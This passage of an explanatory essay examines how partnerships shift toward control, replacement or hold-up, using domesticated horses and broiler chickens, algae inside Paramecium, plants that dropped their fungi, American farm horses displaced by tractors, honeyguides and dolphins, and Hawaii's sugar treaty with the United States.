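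Anthony and colleagues also think people managed and rode horses long before 2200 BCE. They cite horse-milk proteins in the dental plaque of two of 16 people tested from the Yamnaya, who herded on the steppe from about 3200 to 2600 BCE. Five of about 150 Yamnaya skeletons from southeastern Europe show at least four of six changes associated with habitual riding. Each change can have other causes, and other researchers dispute that these skeletons belonged to riders. The genetic evidence is stronger. Liu and colleagues estimated that selection on a gene linked to fear began around 3000 BCE, well before the surge in breeding.

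The disagreement is partly about which stage to call "domestication". Anthony and colleagues treat it as a long process, and Librado and colleagues allow that some people may have ridden horses earlier on a small scale. In the lineage that gave rise to modern horses, calmer animals seem to have been becoming more common for centuries before people bred them at a young age and in large numbers. Eventually, few wild horses remained for domestic horses to rejoin.

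### The broiler chicken

People now control the reproduction of broilers, chickens raised for meat, about as completely as that of any animal. Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers*, measured how this has changed the birds. They used two strains that a Canadian university had kept without further selection since 1957 and 1978, and a commercial strain from 2005. They raised 180 chicks of each on the same modern feed. At 56 days the average bird weighed 905 grams in the 1957 strain, 1,808 in the 1978 strain and 4,202 in the 2005 strain. Since the birds had the same feed and housing, the difference came from breeding. The newest birds also needed about half as much feed per kilogram gained.

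Fast growth has come with damage to the birds. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles and colleagues, 2008) reports that among 51,000 British broilers, assessed at an average age of 40 days, more than a quarter walked badly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk. Lameness probably hurts them. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (Danbury and colleagues, 2000), broilers were given a choice of feeds. Lame birds ate more of the feed containing a painkiller than sound birds did, and the lamest ate the most.

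The parents of broilers inherit the same appetite, but they have to live long enough to breed, and birds that eat as much as they want become too heavy to breed well. Farmers therefore ration their feed, which leaves them hungry. While the birds are growing, they often get less than half of what they would otherwise eat.

Anderson, Loovers and colleagues note in *Architectures of domestication* that Zeder reserves the word "domestication" for relationships in which both species gain in fitness, meaning reproductive success. By that measure, few birds have done as well as the chicken. People slaughtered more than 75 billion chickens in 2023, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

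But farmers slaughter nearly every broiler months before it could reproduce. Small, separate breeding flocks produce the chicks. Boucher and colleagues' two definitions of benefit lead to opposite conclusions here, because the population has grown enormously while almost none of its members have offspring.

These chickens would not exist if people didn't breed them, but their existence benefits them only if their lives are worth living. The evidence on lameness is a reason to doubt that many of their lives are. A species can also become numerous without tight human control, as domestic cats have. LMU's *Later than expected* (2025) puts their number at around one billion.

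### Algae inside a single cell

Nobody can test how the modern broiler's ancestors would have fared without people. Such a comparison is possible with some microbes, because the partners can still live apart. *Paramecium bursaria* is a single-celled pond organism that carries several hundred green algae inside it. The algae supply sugar and oxygen, and the host supplies nitrogen. People had long considered this a mutualism.

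In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) grew hosts with and without algae, and algae without hosts, at light levels of 0, 15, 24 and 48 micromoles of photons per square metre per second. They also gave the hosts either plenty of bacteria to eat or very few.

In the dark, hosts with algae died off, while hosts without them kept growing. At intermediate light, the algae made no difference to the host. At the brightest level, hosts with algae grew about twice as fast as those without when food was plentiful, and five times as fast when it was scarce.

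The algae inside hosts did worse as the light increased. Their numbers peaked at a light level of 15 and were lowest at 48, whereas algae living alone became more numerous with each increase in light. A host needs fewer algae in bright light, because each one makes more sugar, and it seems to have kept their numbers down. The algae inside hosts also photosynthesised less efficiently than free ones, which suggests that the host was limiting their nitrogen. Some algae escaped and lived freely beside the hosts, but only at light levels where the host gained nothing from them. Lowe and colleagues found no condition in which both partners benefited.

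They pointed out that a host might protect its algae from predators and parasites in a pond, whereas a flask has neither. Jenkins (2024), in *Mutualism on the edge*, gives more weight to that protection and thinks the relationship generally benefits both partners. He also writes that the algae have a little leverage. A host can digest its algae, but when it digests many at once, they release RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) that interferes with the host's own genes and harms it.

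Okada, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025), in *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis*, tested hosts and algae in water with light but neither prey nor nitrogen, which Lowe and colleagues had not done. Hosts without algae died within about 17 days. Algae without hosts almost stopped dividing after a week, and by the second week many had lost their colour and some had broken open. When the two lived together, the hosts survived for at least three weeks and the number of algae in each stayed about the same.

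The number of algae stayed the same because the host ate them about as fast as they multiplied. Waste from the digested algae fed the survivors, which grew and divided, and the host ate some of those too. It ate algae even when it had light and could feed on bacteria, though fewer than when it was starving. Okada and colleagues call this "cyclical farming".

The algae's population can gain from living inside a host when the water outside is poor enough, and lose when it isn't. Either way, the host seems to limit their number, and it eats some of them. Unlike broilers, the algae can still live alone. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the conflict itself helps to preserve this ability, because partners that sometimes lose from living together do better if they can also live apart.

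### Did the animals join, or did people take over?

The anthropologist Tim Ingold argued in *From trust to domination* (1994) that herding replaced a relationship of trust with one of domination. In his account, people in hunting societies treat animals as beings that act for themselves and may or may not give themselves up to the hunter, while herders make the decisions for their animals. In a passage that Anderson and colleagues quote, Ingold lists the herder's tools as "the whip, spur, harness and hobble" and says they all work by restricting or forcing movement.

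One weakness of this account is that hunted animals run away from the people who are supposed to trust them, while domestic animals often come when called. Anderson and colleagues also object that a tool can have more than one meaning. Reindeer that know their herder often stop and wait when the lasso touches them, so the rope can work as a signal as well as a restraint.

The science writer Stephen Budiansky took nearly the opposite view from Ingold in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), arguing that domestication was a successful evolutionary strategy for the animals. At the end of the last Ice Age, some adaptable species gained food and protection by associating with people, and their descendants spread over the world while their wild relatives dwindled. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle, whereas their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627.

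This is a fair description of which lineages survived, but it is weak evidence that the animals got a good bargain. Cattle look fortunate partly because people hunted their wild ancestor, the aurochs, and took over its land. Gauthier's rule for fair bargaining would exclude that kind of advantage. The animals also never accepted the terms their descendants live under. Wolves that were better off near camps made no agreement about how people would later breed dogs such as pugs, and natural selection could not have enforced one.

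Both views assume that people and animals settled into one kind of relationship. In *Animal Autonomy and Intermittent Coexistences*, Stépanoff, Marchina and colleagues (2017) found much more variety in six herding systems in Siberia and Mongolia. Herders there often let their animals roam with little supervision, and switch between five ways of managing them depending on the season, the species and the danger from wolves. The table follows Stépanoff and colleagues' account of who usually does what.

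| Way of herding | Breeding | Choosing pasture | Finding food | Protection | Starting contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal freedom | Animals | Animals | Animals | Animals | Humans |
| Attraction to the camp | Humans | Animals | Animals | Animals | Animals |
| Regular checking | Humans | Animals | Animals | Animals | Humans |
| Constant watching | Humans | Humans | Animals | Humans | Humans |
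| Captivity | Humans | Humans | Humans | Humans | Humans |

The Tozhu of southern Siberia keep small herds of reindeer for riding and milk. They let the reindeer roam unwatched, and the animals usually come back by themselves after a few days for the salt the herders offer and the smoky fires that keep mosquitoes away. The Eveny of Kamchatka let their horses go for the winter and spend several days looking for them in spring. Most return to work easily, but some stallions become impossible to catch.

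These animals can still leave, and sometimes they do. In the 1970s, Soviet planners moved more than a thousand reindeer to an unfamiliar region, and within a few months the reindeer had disappeared. A herder whose animals can walk away has to give them a reason to stay, so the animals have leverage even if they don't know it.

But the table also shows that humans manage breeding in every way of herding except seasonal freedom, even in the two where the animals choose their own pasture and look after themselves. Herders also castrate males and decide which animals to kill. Many apologise to an animal as they slaughter it, which Stépanoff and colleagues take as evidence that herders don't regard their animals as mere goods. That seems right, but the apology doesn't give the animal a way to refuse. By the definition of domination used here, a Tozhu reindeer is only partly dominated because it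 can still leave, whereas a broiler chicken can't.

### What an observer could have seen

Animals' bodies would have shown little sign of early domestication. The goats of Ganj Dareh were the size of wild goats, and the earliest dogs' skeletons may have been indistinguishable from wolves'. The University of Oxford (2026), announcing the new dog genomes, pointed out that tameness leaves no archaeological trace. Even with DNA, Bergström and colleagues could identify only 141 of 216 sets of remains as dog or wolf.

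A visitor to Ganj Dareh at the time could have noticed that people killed young males and spared females. On the steppe, a visitor who lived long enough might have noticed that people kept the calmer foals, mated related horses and bred mares earlier than before. In either place, it would have been worth asking whether an animal that wandered off could feed itself, whether it could find a mate, and whether any wild herd remained for it to join. For cats, the answer to all three questions stayed yes for thousands of years.

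These observations would have shown how much control people already had, but they would not have been enough to predict how much more people would gain. A wildcat at an Egyptian granary and a wolf at the edge of a camp may have looked equally free, but their descendants ended up with very different degrees of control over their own breeding. Population growth would have been misleading. Around 2200 BCE, the domestic horse was multiplying faster than at any other time in the record that Librado and colleagues reconstructed, in the same generations that people took over its breeding.

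## Replacement of the partner: plants and fungi, working horses, honeyguides

A partner can lose its place even if nobody takes control of its breeding, because the other side may find another way to get what it supplied. The imaginary town replaced the valley when the town's chemist invented a synthetic dye. Plants have replaced their fungal partners many times over hundreds of millions of years, and American farmers replaced their horses over about forty years.

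### Plants that gave up their fungi

Most land plants feed arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live in their roots and spread fine threads through the soil. The fungi bring the plant some nitrogen and water, but mainly phosphorus, which is hard for roots to reach because it barely moves in soil. But 10 to 20 per cent of plant species have no such fungi. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, the biologist Gijsbert Werner and colleagues (2018) asked how those plants manage without them.

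They collected reports on 3,736 living species of seed plants and placed the species on an evolutionary tree. If a whole family lacks the fungi but its nearest relatives have them, the family's common ancestor probably lost them once. Werner and colleagues applied this reasoning to the entire tree with a statistical model that estimates how often lineages gain and lose the fungi. They let those rates differ between lineages, since some plants might give up fungi more readily than others. In the best-fitting model, some lineages nearly always keep the fungi, some gain and lose them easily, and some stay without them.

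The first seed plants almost certainly had the fungi (with a probability of 99.6 per cent in the model). Their descendants lost the fungi completely about 25 times, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 across 100 versions of the tree. This count underestimates how often such partnerships end, because it leaves out plants that dropped one kind of arbuscular fungus and kept another.

Werner and colleagues then recorded which species had another source of nutrients. About 820 had other root partners, such as nitrogen-fixing bacteria or a different type of fungus. Another 109 got nutrients by trapping insects, parasitising other organisms or growing dense clusters of fine roots. Plants that had lost the old fungi usually had one of these alternatives, and a model in which the two traits evolve together fitted the data far better than one in which they evolve separately. Pines switched to a different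 type of fungus more than 200 million years ago and never went back. By contrast, every lineage with neither the old fungi nor a known alternative is less than 30 million years old.

Plants that lose the fungi without an alternative may soon die out or take the fungi back. Some may instead have other partners that biologists haven't noticed, as with one relative of the cabbage that turned out to get phosphate from an unrelated fungus. The evolutionary tree shows only the breakdowns that lasted, so we can't use it to count the plants that gave up their fungi and left no descendants.

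Some plants lost the old fungi before they evolved a substitute. Others acquired a second partner while they still had the first, but this arrangement seems to have been unstable, probably because the two partners supplied such similar things that it wasn't worth maintaining both. Emerson recommended finding another supplier as a way for a dependent side to reduce its partner's power. The original supplier may then be dropped, as happened to some plants' fungi.

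We know less about how the fungi fared, because Werner and colleagues followed only the plants. Arbuscular fungi can't complete their lives without a plant, but many can live on a wide range of species, so losing one lineage of hosts may not have been a disaster for them. The tree also can't show whether the fungi remained good partners until the plants dropped them. Some may have become parasites first, which would have favored plants that switched.

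### A cell without mitochondria

Mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food in most complex cells, descend from bacteria that began to live inside another cell. They have since lost 1,000 to 3,000 genes or passed them to the host, and can no longer live alone. Many microbes that live with little oxygen get their energy in other ways but keep shrunken remnants of mitochondria, usually because the remnants assemble clusters of iron and sulphur that some essential proteins need.

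Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, describe the first known exception, *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts. Their team sequenced its genes and found none of the characteristic mitochondrial proteins, although they easily found the proteins of other cell structures with similar searches. The organism makes its iron–sulphur clusters without mitochondria, using proteins that originally came from bacteria.

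A search can miss genes that have changed a great deal, so it matters that later searches agreed. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, used several methods and found no convincing mitochondrial proteins in *Monocercomonoides* or two of its relatives. They date the loss to about 100 million years ago. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* compared 203 species and predicted fewer mitochondrial proteins for *Monocercomonoides* than for any other.

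In this case the replacement seems to have come before the loss. A more distant relative, *Paratrimastix*, has the same bacterial proteins and lacks the old mitochondrial system for making the clusters, but it still has a reduced mitochondrion. The common ancestor of the two organisms apparently already had the new system, and only one line of its descendants later lost the mitochondrion.

A partner may still be needed after its main service is replaced. In the parasite that causes amoebic dysentery, the remnant of the mitochondrion neither supplies energy nor makes iron–sulphur clusters. Karnkowska and Hampl think the parasite keeps the remnant because it makes sulphur compounds needed to form cysts.

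### How often mutualisms end

In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms noted that theorists had worried mostly about mutualists evolving into parasites. The evolutionary trees then available suggested that this was fairly rare and that partners more often returned to living alone. Megan Frederickson went further, arguing in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) that biologists had exaggerated how fragile mutualisms are and that partners' interests conflict less than theorists often assume.

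The evidence from plants supports both views. Their partnership with the fungi has lasted for more than 350 million years in most lineages. Lineages with neither the fungi nor an alternative gain the fungi about ten times as fast as lineages with the fungi lose them. When the partnership ended for good, something else had usually replaced the fungi. But both the theory and the evolutionary trees concern partners that evolve slowly in fairly familiar conditions, and a mutualism that is stable in those conditions can end very quickly in new ones.

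In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (2025), Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues tested this with two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One couldn't make the amino acid isoleucine and the other couldn't make methionine, so each depended on what the other released. In normal conditions the two strains lived together for about 80 generations. The researchers also exposed 48 mixed populations to salt and another 48 to a toxic chemical. Nearly all shrank towards extinction, but 37 of those in salt and 41 of those exposed to the chemical recovered.

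In every population that recovered, only the strain that had been unable to make isoleucine survived. Mutations in other genes now let it live without its partner. It had hardly needed to adapt to the salt or the chemical. The pair had been more fragile than self-sufficient bacteria, so becoming self-sufficient was enough to save this strain.

This dependence was easy to undo because the researchers had created it by disabling one gene in each strain. A mitochondrion that has lost a thousand genes cannot regain its independence this way. Still, the experiment shows that harsh conditions can end a mutualism even when both partners have cooperated, because the first partner to evolve the ability to live alone no longer needs the other.

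### The American working horse

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959). Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that a grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. At the peak in 1915, horses and mules consumed the crops of 93 million acres, 79 million for those on farms and 14 million for those in cities and mines. The farm horses and mules also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960 the cropland feeding horses and mules had fallen to 5 million acres, and farmers used most of the freed land to produce food for people.

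Demand for horses at first grew as engines spread. Railways increased it during the nineteenth century because horses had to cart the extra goods and passengers to and from the stations, as the historian Ann Norton Greene describes in *Horses at Work* (2008). Horse and mule numbers were still growing when cars appeared, from 21.5 million in 1900 to 26.5 million in 1915, according to figures in Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007). The First World War also helped keep up horse prices.

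It is much less clear that tractors ever created work for horses. Many farmers who bought one took on more land, and early tractors couldn't do every job on it. But *The Horse and Mule Outlook* (Frame, 1927) cites a survey of 100 Illinois farms in the winter of 1918–1919, which found that each tractor had displaced about two and a half horses.

The table combines Kilby's horse and mule numbers, which are slightly lower than Csorba's for 1920, with Olmstead and Rhode's figures for tractors.

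| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 47% | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 72% (in 1959) | 97% |

The number of horses was one of the last figures to start falling. Frame found that the purchasing power of a horse peaked in 1911, while the number of horses and mules on farms kept rising until 1919. It took about four years to raise a horse to working age, and farmers usually needed a year or two to notice that there were too many. So young horses bred in good years kept joining the herd after the market had weakened. The average price of a horse was $146 in 1910, $119 in 1920 and $76 in 1924.

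The number of horses in towns and mines was already falling while farm herds grew. There were about 3.45 million horses and mules off farms in 1910 and a little over 2 million in 1920. After that the estimates differ widely. Olmstead and Rhode cite 380,000 for 1925, and Frame gives 1.7 million for 1926.

Breeders also reacted before the herds shrank. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) peaked around 1915, and within ten years it had typically fallen by more than two thirds. There were 88 foals for every 1,000 horses and mules in 1910, 63 in 1920 and 34 in 1926. Frame reports that at the breeding rates of the mid-1920s, replacing all the country's horses would have taken almost 28 years, longer than most of them could be expected to live.

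Olmstead and Rhode explain this with a ratio they were tempted to call "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, an economic measure, and Dobbin, a traditional name for a farm horse. It is the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one. Suppose that raising a colt costs $100 and a grown horse sells for $80. A farmer who already owns a horse may still benefit from working it for another ten years, but raising another would lose money. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting fall of 10 per cent in the ratio reduced foals per horse by roughly 7 to 9 per cent.

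By the mid-1920s, horses and mules usually made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power that farmers added each year, yet in 1930 they still supplied 60 per cent of all the pulling power on farms. Anyone looking at the fields could see that farmers still depended on these animals, but not that farmers had largely stopped investing in them.

Horses stayed in work as long as they did partly because they became cheap. As tractors replaced them in the North and trucks replaced them in cities, surplus animals lowered horse prices everywhere, and feed became cheaper too. In the states from Kentucky to Mississippi and Alabama, barely one farm in a hundred had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had halved since 1920. Some Californian tractor dealers took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market. Low prices slowed the spread of tractors in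 the South but also made it pointless to breed more horses.

Horses also stayed because tractors took over their jobs one at a time. The first petrol tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. A model introduced in 1924 could, and the rubber tyres that manufacturers began to fit in 1932 made tractors better at hauling. In 1940 about four fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. By then few jobs still required a horse, and Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed them by the early 1940s. Csorba reports that in 1956 two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them for fewer than ten days a year.

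People who knew the trade well did not foresee how far tractors would displace horses. Writing for Missouri farmers in 1927, Frame expected the displacement to continue, particularly on large farms, but he did not think the horseless farm was near. His view was reasonable, because horse prices had risen and fallen in a cycle of about 22 years since at least the 1860s. Little breeding took place during a slump, which had always led to a shortage and then a recovery. Government experts were also warning of a coming shortage of work animals. Frame thought the old cycle would resume once tractors had taken all the work they could, but nobody knew how much work that was, because engineers were still improving the tractor.

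Most of the horses were not slaughtered, at least before the Second World War. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 per cent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor. Because so few foals were born, the average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935, and the herds shrank as animals died. But by 1956, nearly half of the animals that disappeared were slaughtered, mostly for dog and cat food.

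People's control of breeding made such a gradual end possible. In 1920 the United States had more than 8 million geldings (castrated males) and only 129,000 stallions, so horses could hardly multiply unless their owners arranged it. Yet horses can still thrive in the wild. Kilby notes that feral herds in the American West can double every five years where they have no predators. But they need land, and people own it or manage it for other purposes. Federal managers hold these herds to a set size by removing animals and using contraceptives. A working horse therefore had a poor disagreement point even though it was physically able to live without people.

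Horse numbers reached their lowest point in the 1950s and then rose again as people began to keep more horses for sport and company, though the need for working horses never returned. A survey for the American Horse Council, an industry group, put the total at 9.2 million in 2003. The Department of Agriculture counted only 3.75 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys in 2002, but its census left out most of those kept by people who don't farm.

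### Honeyguides and fishing dolphins

A few wild animals work with people without belonging to them. The greater honeyguide, a small African bird, leads people to bees' nests by calling and flitting from tree to tree. The people smoke out the bees, open the nest and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind. The bird could not get into most of these nests without human help.

In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues tested whether honeyguides respond specifically to the loud trill and grunt that Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique use to attract them. The researchers walked through the bush playing recordings of this call, of other human sounds, or of another animal. A honeyguide led them on 66 per cent of walks with the honey-hunters' call, compared with about 33 per cent with the other sounds. The call also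 raised the chance of being shown a bees' nest from 16 to 54 per cent. So the birds are more willing to lead someone who seems to be looking for honey than someone making other sounds.

At Laguna in southern Brazil, people have fished with wild bottlenose dolphins for more than a century. The dolphins drive shoals of mullet towards fishers standing in the shallows, who throw their nets when a dolphin gives a cue, such as a sudden dive. Mauricio Cantor and colleagues filmed and recorded these encounters for *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism* (2023). Fishers caught more when they timed their throws to the dolphins' behaviour, and the dolphins also hunted more successfully when they and the fishers acted together. Dolphins that took part had a survival rate about 13 per cent higher than those that didn't, largely because they spent less time near other fishing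 gear that can entangle and drown them.

Neither side controls the other in these partnerships. Honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and people have no say in which of them breed. The bird and the honey-hunter can each ignore the other, which gives both some leverage, and both have reason to keep cooperating while the gains last.

Even so, these partnerships are fading in many places. People who can buy sugar or keep bees in hives have less reason to follow a honeyguide. Some nature reserves forbid honey-hunting, and young people who find other work may never learn how to do it. The birds haven't become worse at finding bees' nests. At Laguna the main problem is a shortage of mullet, which makes fishing with dolphins less rewarding. Cantor and colleagues' model predicts that if the mullet continue to decline and fishers give up the practice, the cooperation could disappear.

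When people lose interest, these animals are in a better position than the farm horse was. Honeyguides also eat insects, can sometimes find wax by themselves, and choose their own mates, so the species doesn't depend on people to breed it. The dolphins of Laguna can catch mullet without the fishers, but they would have to do it in waters where other people set nets, without the safety of staying near the fishers on the beach.

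## Investment that only one buyer can repay: Hawaii and the United States

Honeyguides and dolphins can still feed themselves if people stop cooperating with them, but a country that invests in its most profitable trade can lose the ability to do without its trading partner. Marjorie Bowker, a retired Canadian judge, warned of this in a 1988 pamphlet against Canada's free trade agreement with the United States. Either country could cancel the agreement on six months' notice, and some Canadians saw this as a way out. Bowker replied that once Canadian firms had refitted their factories to sell to Americans, the United States could win new concessions by threatening to cancel.

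The economist John McLaren modeled her objection in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade* (1994), which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1997. He showed that trade with a large country can leave a small one worse off than if the large one did not exist.

### How good exports make a bad bargain

Suppose each worker in a small country can make 4 sacks of sugar or 1 bolt of cloth in a year. In a much larger country, a worker can make 1 sack or 1 bolt, so one sack trades for one bolt there. Everyone wants some of both goods. We can measure a worker's standard of living as twice the square root of the product of sacks and bolts.

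Without foreign trade, a worker in the small country does best by spending half the year on each good. The worker makes 2 sacks and half a bolt, which gives a standard of living of 2. With open trade, the worker makes 4 sacks, sells 2 of them for 2 bolts, and has a standard of living of 4.

In McLaren's model, workers choose what to make before the two governments negotiate over trade, and they can't switch afterwards. Open trade produces the most for the two countries together, so the workers expect the talks to succeed and all choose sugar.

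If the talks then fail, the large country puts a very high tariff on sugar. The small country's people have no cloth of their own, so they go on exporting half their sugar and get almost no cloth for it. Their standard of living falls nearly to zero, while the large country gains almost the full value of the 2 sacks that each worker exports. Per worker, the disagreement points are therefore 0 for the small country and 2 for the large one. Open trade produces 4, which leaves 2 to share. Under Nash's rule the two countries split this evenly, so the small country gets 1 and the large one gets 3.

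The two countries end up with open trade, but the small one gives up 3 of its 4 units to get it. It could do this through concessions on something else, such as energy prices or military arrangements. That leaves it with 1 unit, half of what it would have had alone. It would have done better if its workers had expected a trade war instead of cooperation. A fifth of them would have gone on making cloth, the large country would have chosen a lower tariff, and the small country would have ended with 2 units.

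No worker can prevent this alone. A worker who made cloth would earn 1 instead of 4, still owe a share of the payment, and hardly change the country's bargaining position.

### When the loss disappears

The small country can still end up better off if trade is productive enough. The table repeats the calculation for different amounts of sugar per worker.

| Sacks a worker can make | Standard of living alone | Open trade with no payment | Open trade after bargaining |
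|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 6.25 |

In this version, open trade has to more than quadruple the small country's standard of living before the bargain beats self-sufficiency. The threshold is lower if sugar and cloth are closer substitutes, since people can then manage with little cloth. If the two goods are poorer substitutes than in the example, the small country loses everything, however large the gains from trade.

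These results are extreme because the workers cannot undo their choice at all. If they could go back to making cloth as soon as the talks failed, the small country's disagreement point would stay at 2 and it would gain from the agreement. Real investments fall in between. A sugar mill may be useless for anything else, but a farmer can replant a field with another crop.

The small country can also avoid the loss by specialising less. Cole, Haley and Lowen (2008) found in *A note on bilateral trade agreements in the presence of irreversible investment* that partial specialisation can leave the country better off than self-sufficiency, even when investment is irreversible and the talks come later. In the example, keeping a tenth of the workers in cloth raises the outcome from 1 to about 2.1, and keeping a third there raises it to 2.3. But each of those workers could earn four times as much from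 sugar, so the government would have to subsidise cloth or discourage sugar. McLaren recommends such a subsidy. He also suspects that several large trading partners would help, though he did not model this.

An agreement signed before the workers choose would not help in this model, because the large country already expects to get 3 of the 4 units and no early agreement could make both sides better off. A firm that foresees such a trap can refuse to invest, but a country's workers and investors decide separately, so the country may end up in it even if everyone foresees it.

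A government can refuse to make such an investment when it is a single large project. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, studied these "political hold-up problems" and argued that international institutions most help pairs of states that find cooperation hardest. Carnegie gives the example of talks in 1976 about a gas pipeline from Mexico to the United States. Mexico worried that once the pipeline was built, the United States might threaten to cut its imports or seize the pipeline to extract political concessions. The two governments failed to agree at the time, so both gave up the gains from the trade.

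### The treaty of 1876

Hawaii had been a single kingdom since 1810. Its planters sold sugar to California, but La Croix's *Economic History of Hawaii* reports that an American tariff of 20 to 42 per cent held the industry back between 1850 and 1870. In February 1874 sugar interests helped to elect King Kalākaua over Queen Emma, who favoured closer ties with Britain. He immediately sought a trade treaty with the United States. From 1876 the treaty let Hawaiian sugar into the United States, and most American manufactures into Hawaii, free of duty. After seven years, either side could end it on a year's notice.

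Many people in Hawaii already saw a danger to the kingdom's independence. In 1868 a clerk on an American warship warned King Kamehameha V that a few American and English residents were urging a revolution to bring the islands under the American flag. In 1873 King Lunalilo's ministers proposed offering the United States Pearl Harbor in return for a trade treaty, but the king withdrew the offer after Native Hawaiians objected. Joseph Nāwahī, a Native Hawaiian legislator, opposed the later treaty as a first step towards annexation, even though it did not give up the harbour.

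American supporters of the treaty also thought mainly about control of the islands. The economist Frank Taussig recounts in *Hawaii*, a chapter on the sugar tariff, that they feared Britain would take the islands and wanted a coaling station there. The treaty barred Hawaii from leasing its ports to any other power. Speakers in the American debates said that sugar planting would become more profitable, but nobody expected it to grow much. So people on both sides foresaw that the treaty could lead to American control, but they didn't foresee how much the growth of sugar would contribute to it.

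Hawaii exported 21 million pounds of sugar to the United States in 1876, 114 million in 1883 and 224.5 million in 1890. Plantations employed 3,921 people in 1872 and 20,536 in 1892. Most of the new workers came from China, Japan and Portugal on contracts that bound them for three to five years at fixed wages. Planters put their profits into mills, land and irrigation. Taussig's *Hawaii* cites a writer who found that the islands supplied the Pacific coast with wheat and potatoes in the 1850s but later imported most of their food.

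The planters, who were mostly American or of American descent, took most of the gain. Americans still imported most of their sugar from countries whose sugar was subject to the duty, which kept the price up by about two cents a pound. Hawaiian planters sold at that price without paying the duty, so they kept the two cents and American consumers saved nothing.

Native Hawaiians gained much less. Their numbers fell from 51,531 in 1872 to 40,622 in 1890, continuing a decline that foreign diseases had begun a century earlier. According to La Croix, by the end of the century foreigners and large estates owned most of the land that did not belong to the government.

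### Pearl Harbor and the constitution of 1887

La Croix and Grandy's *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade* (1997) argues that the treaty steadily weakened Hawaii's bargaining position by working as intended. By 1883 the planters had built an industry that depended on duty-free access to the American market. The United States, meanwhile, sold only a tiny share of its exports to Hawaii and was losing more revenue each year. Somerville's *A Sweet Deal* cites La Croix and Grandy's estimate that the United States gave up $2.5 million in duties in 1882. Ending the treaty would have ruined many planters and brought money into the American Treasury.

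The United States demanded access to Pearl Harbor as a condition of renewing the treaty. The king and most Native Hawaiians opposed further concessions, while the planters had strong reasons to want it renewed. In July 1887 a group made up largely of white businessmen and missionaries' descendants, backed by a militia, forced Kalākaua to accept a new cabinet and constitution. The constitution took away most of his power, set property and income requirements that kept most Native Hawaiians from voting for the upper house, and barred Asians from voting altogether. A pro-American government won the election in September, and in October the king signed the renewal, which gave the United States rights at Pearl Harbor while the treaty lasted.

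In McLaren's model, everyone in the small country shares the payment. In Hawaii, the planters kept their duty-free market, while the kingdom gave up control of a harbour. The planters therefore gained the most from the concession but bore little of the loss, and they had become rich enough to impose it on everyone else.

The revolt had causes besides sugar. Andrade's *The Hawaiian Coinage Controversy* describes political and economic upsets between 1880 and 1886 that sharpened antagonism between classes and races. Some of the king's opponents might have moved against him even without a treaty to renew, but the treaty gave the planters an urgent reason to want a government that would accept the American terms.

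### The McKinley Tariff and the end of the kingdom

In 1890 the American Congress passed the McKinley Tariff, which let in sugar from every country duty-free and paid American growers two cents a pound. Hawaiian planters lost their advantage over other foreign growers and didn't get the payment. According to Taussig's *Hawaii*, the price of sugar in the islands reportedly fell from $100 to $60 a ton in a single day, a drop of two cents a pound, which equaled the old duty. Hawaii's total exports fell from $13 million in 1890 to $8 million in 1892.

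The planters could still sell their sugar, and their output did not fall in those years, but they had lost the price that had made their new mills and irrigation works so profitable. Only the United States could offer that price, and it could do so again by extending the payment to Hawaii. Castle writes in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894* (1999) that many planters and businessmen who had opposed annexation now saw it as the only lasting solution.

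The American secretary of state, James Blaine, offered Hawaii the payment in 1891. In return, he wanted a permanent and exclusive naval station at Pearl Harbor and the right to land troops to restore order. He also wanted Hawaii to inform the United States before making a treaty with any other power. Queen Liliʻuokalani, who succeeded her brother Kalākaua that year, rejected all of it.

In January 1893 the queen proposed a new constitution to restore some of the monarchy's power. A group of American residents overthrew her with help from the American minister in Honolulu and troops from an American warship. The white minority dominated the new government, which asked the United States to annex the islands. President Cleveland opposed annexation but did not restore the queen. In 1894 Congress put a duty back on foreign sugar, which made Hawaii's exemption valuable again.

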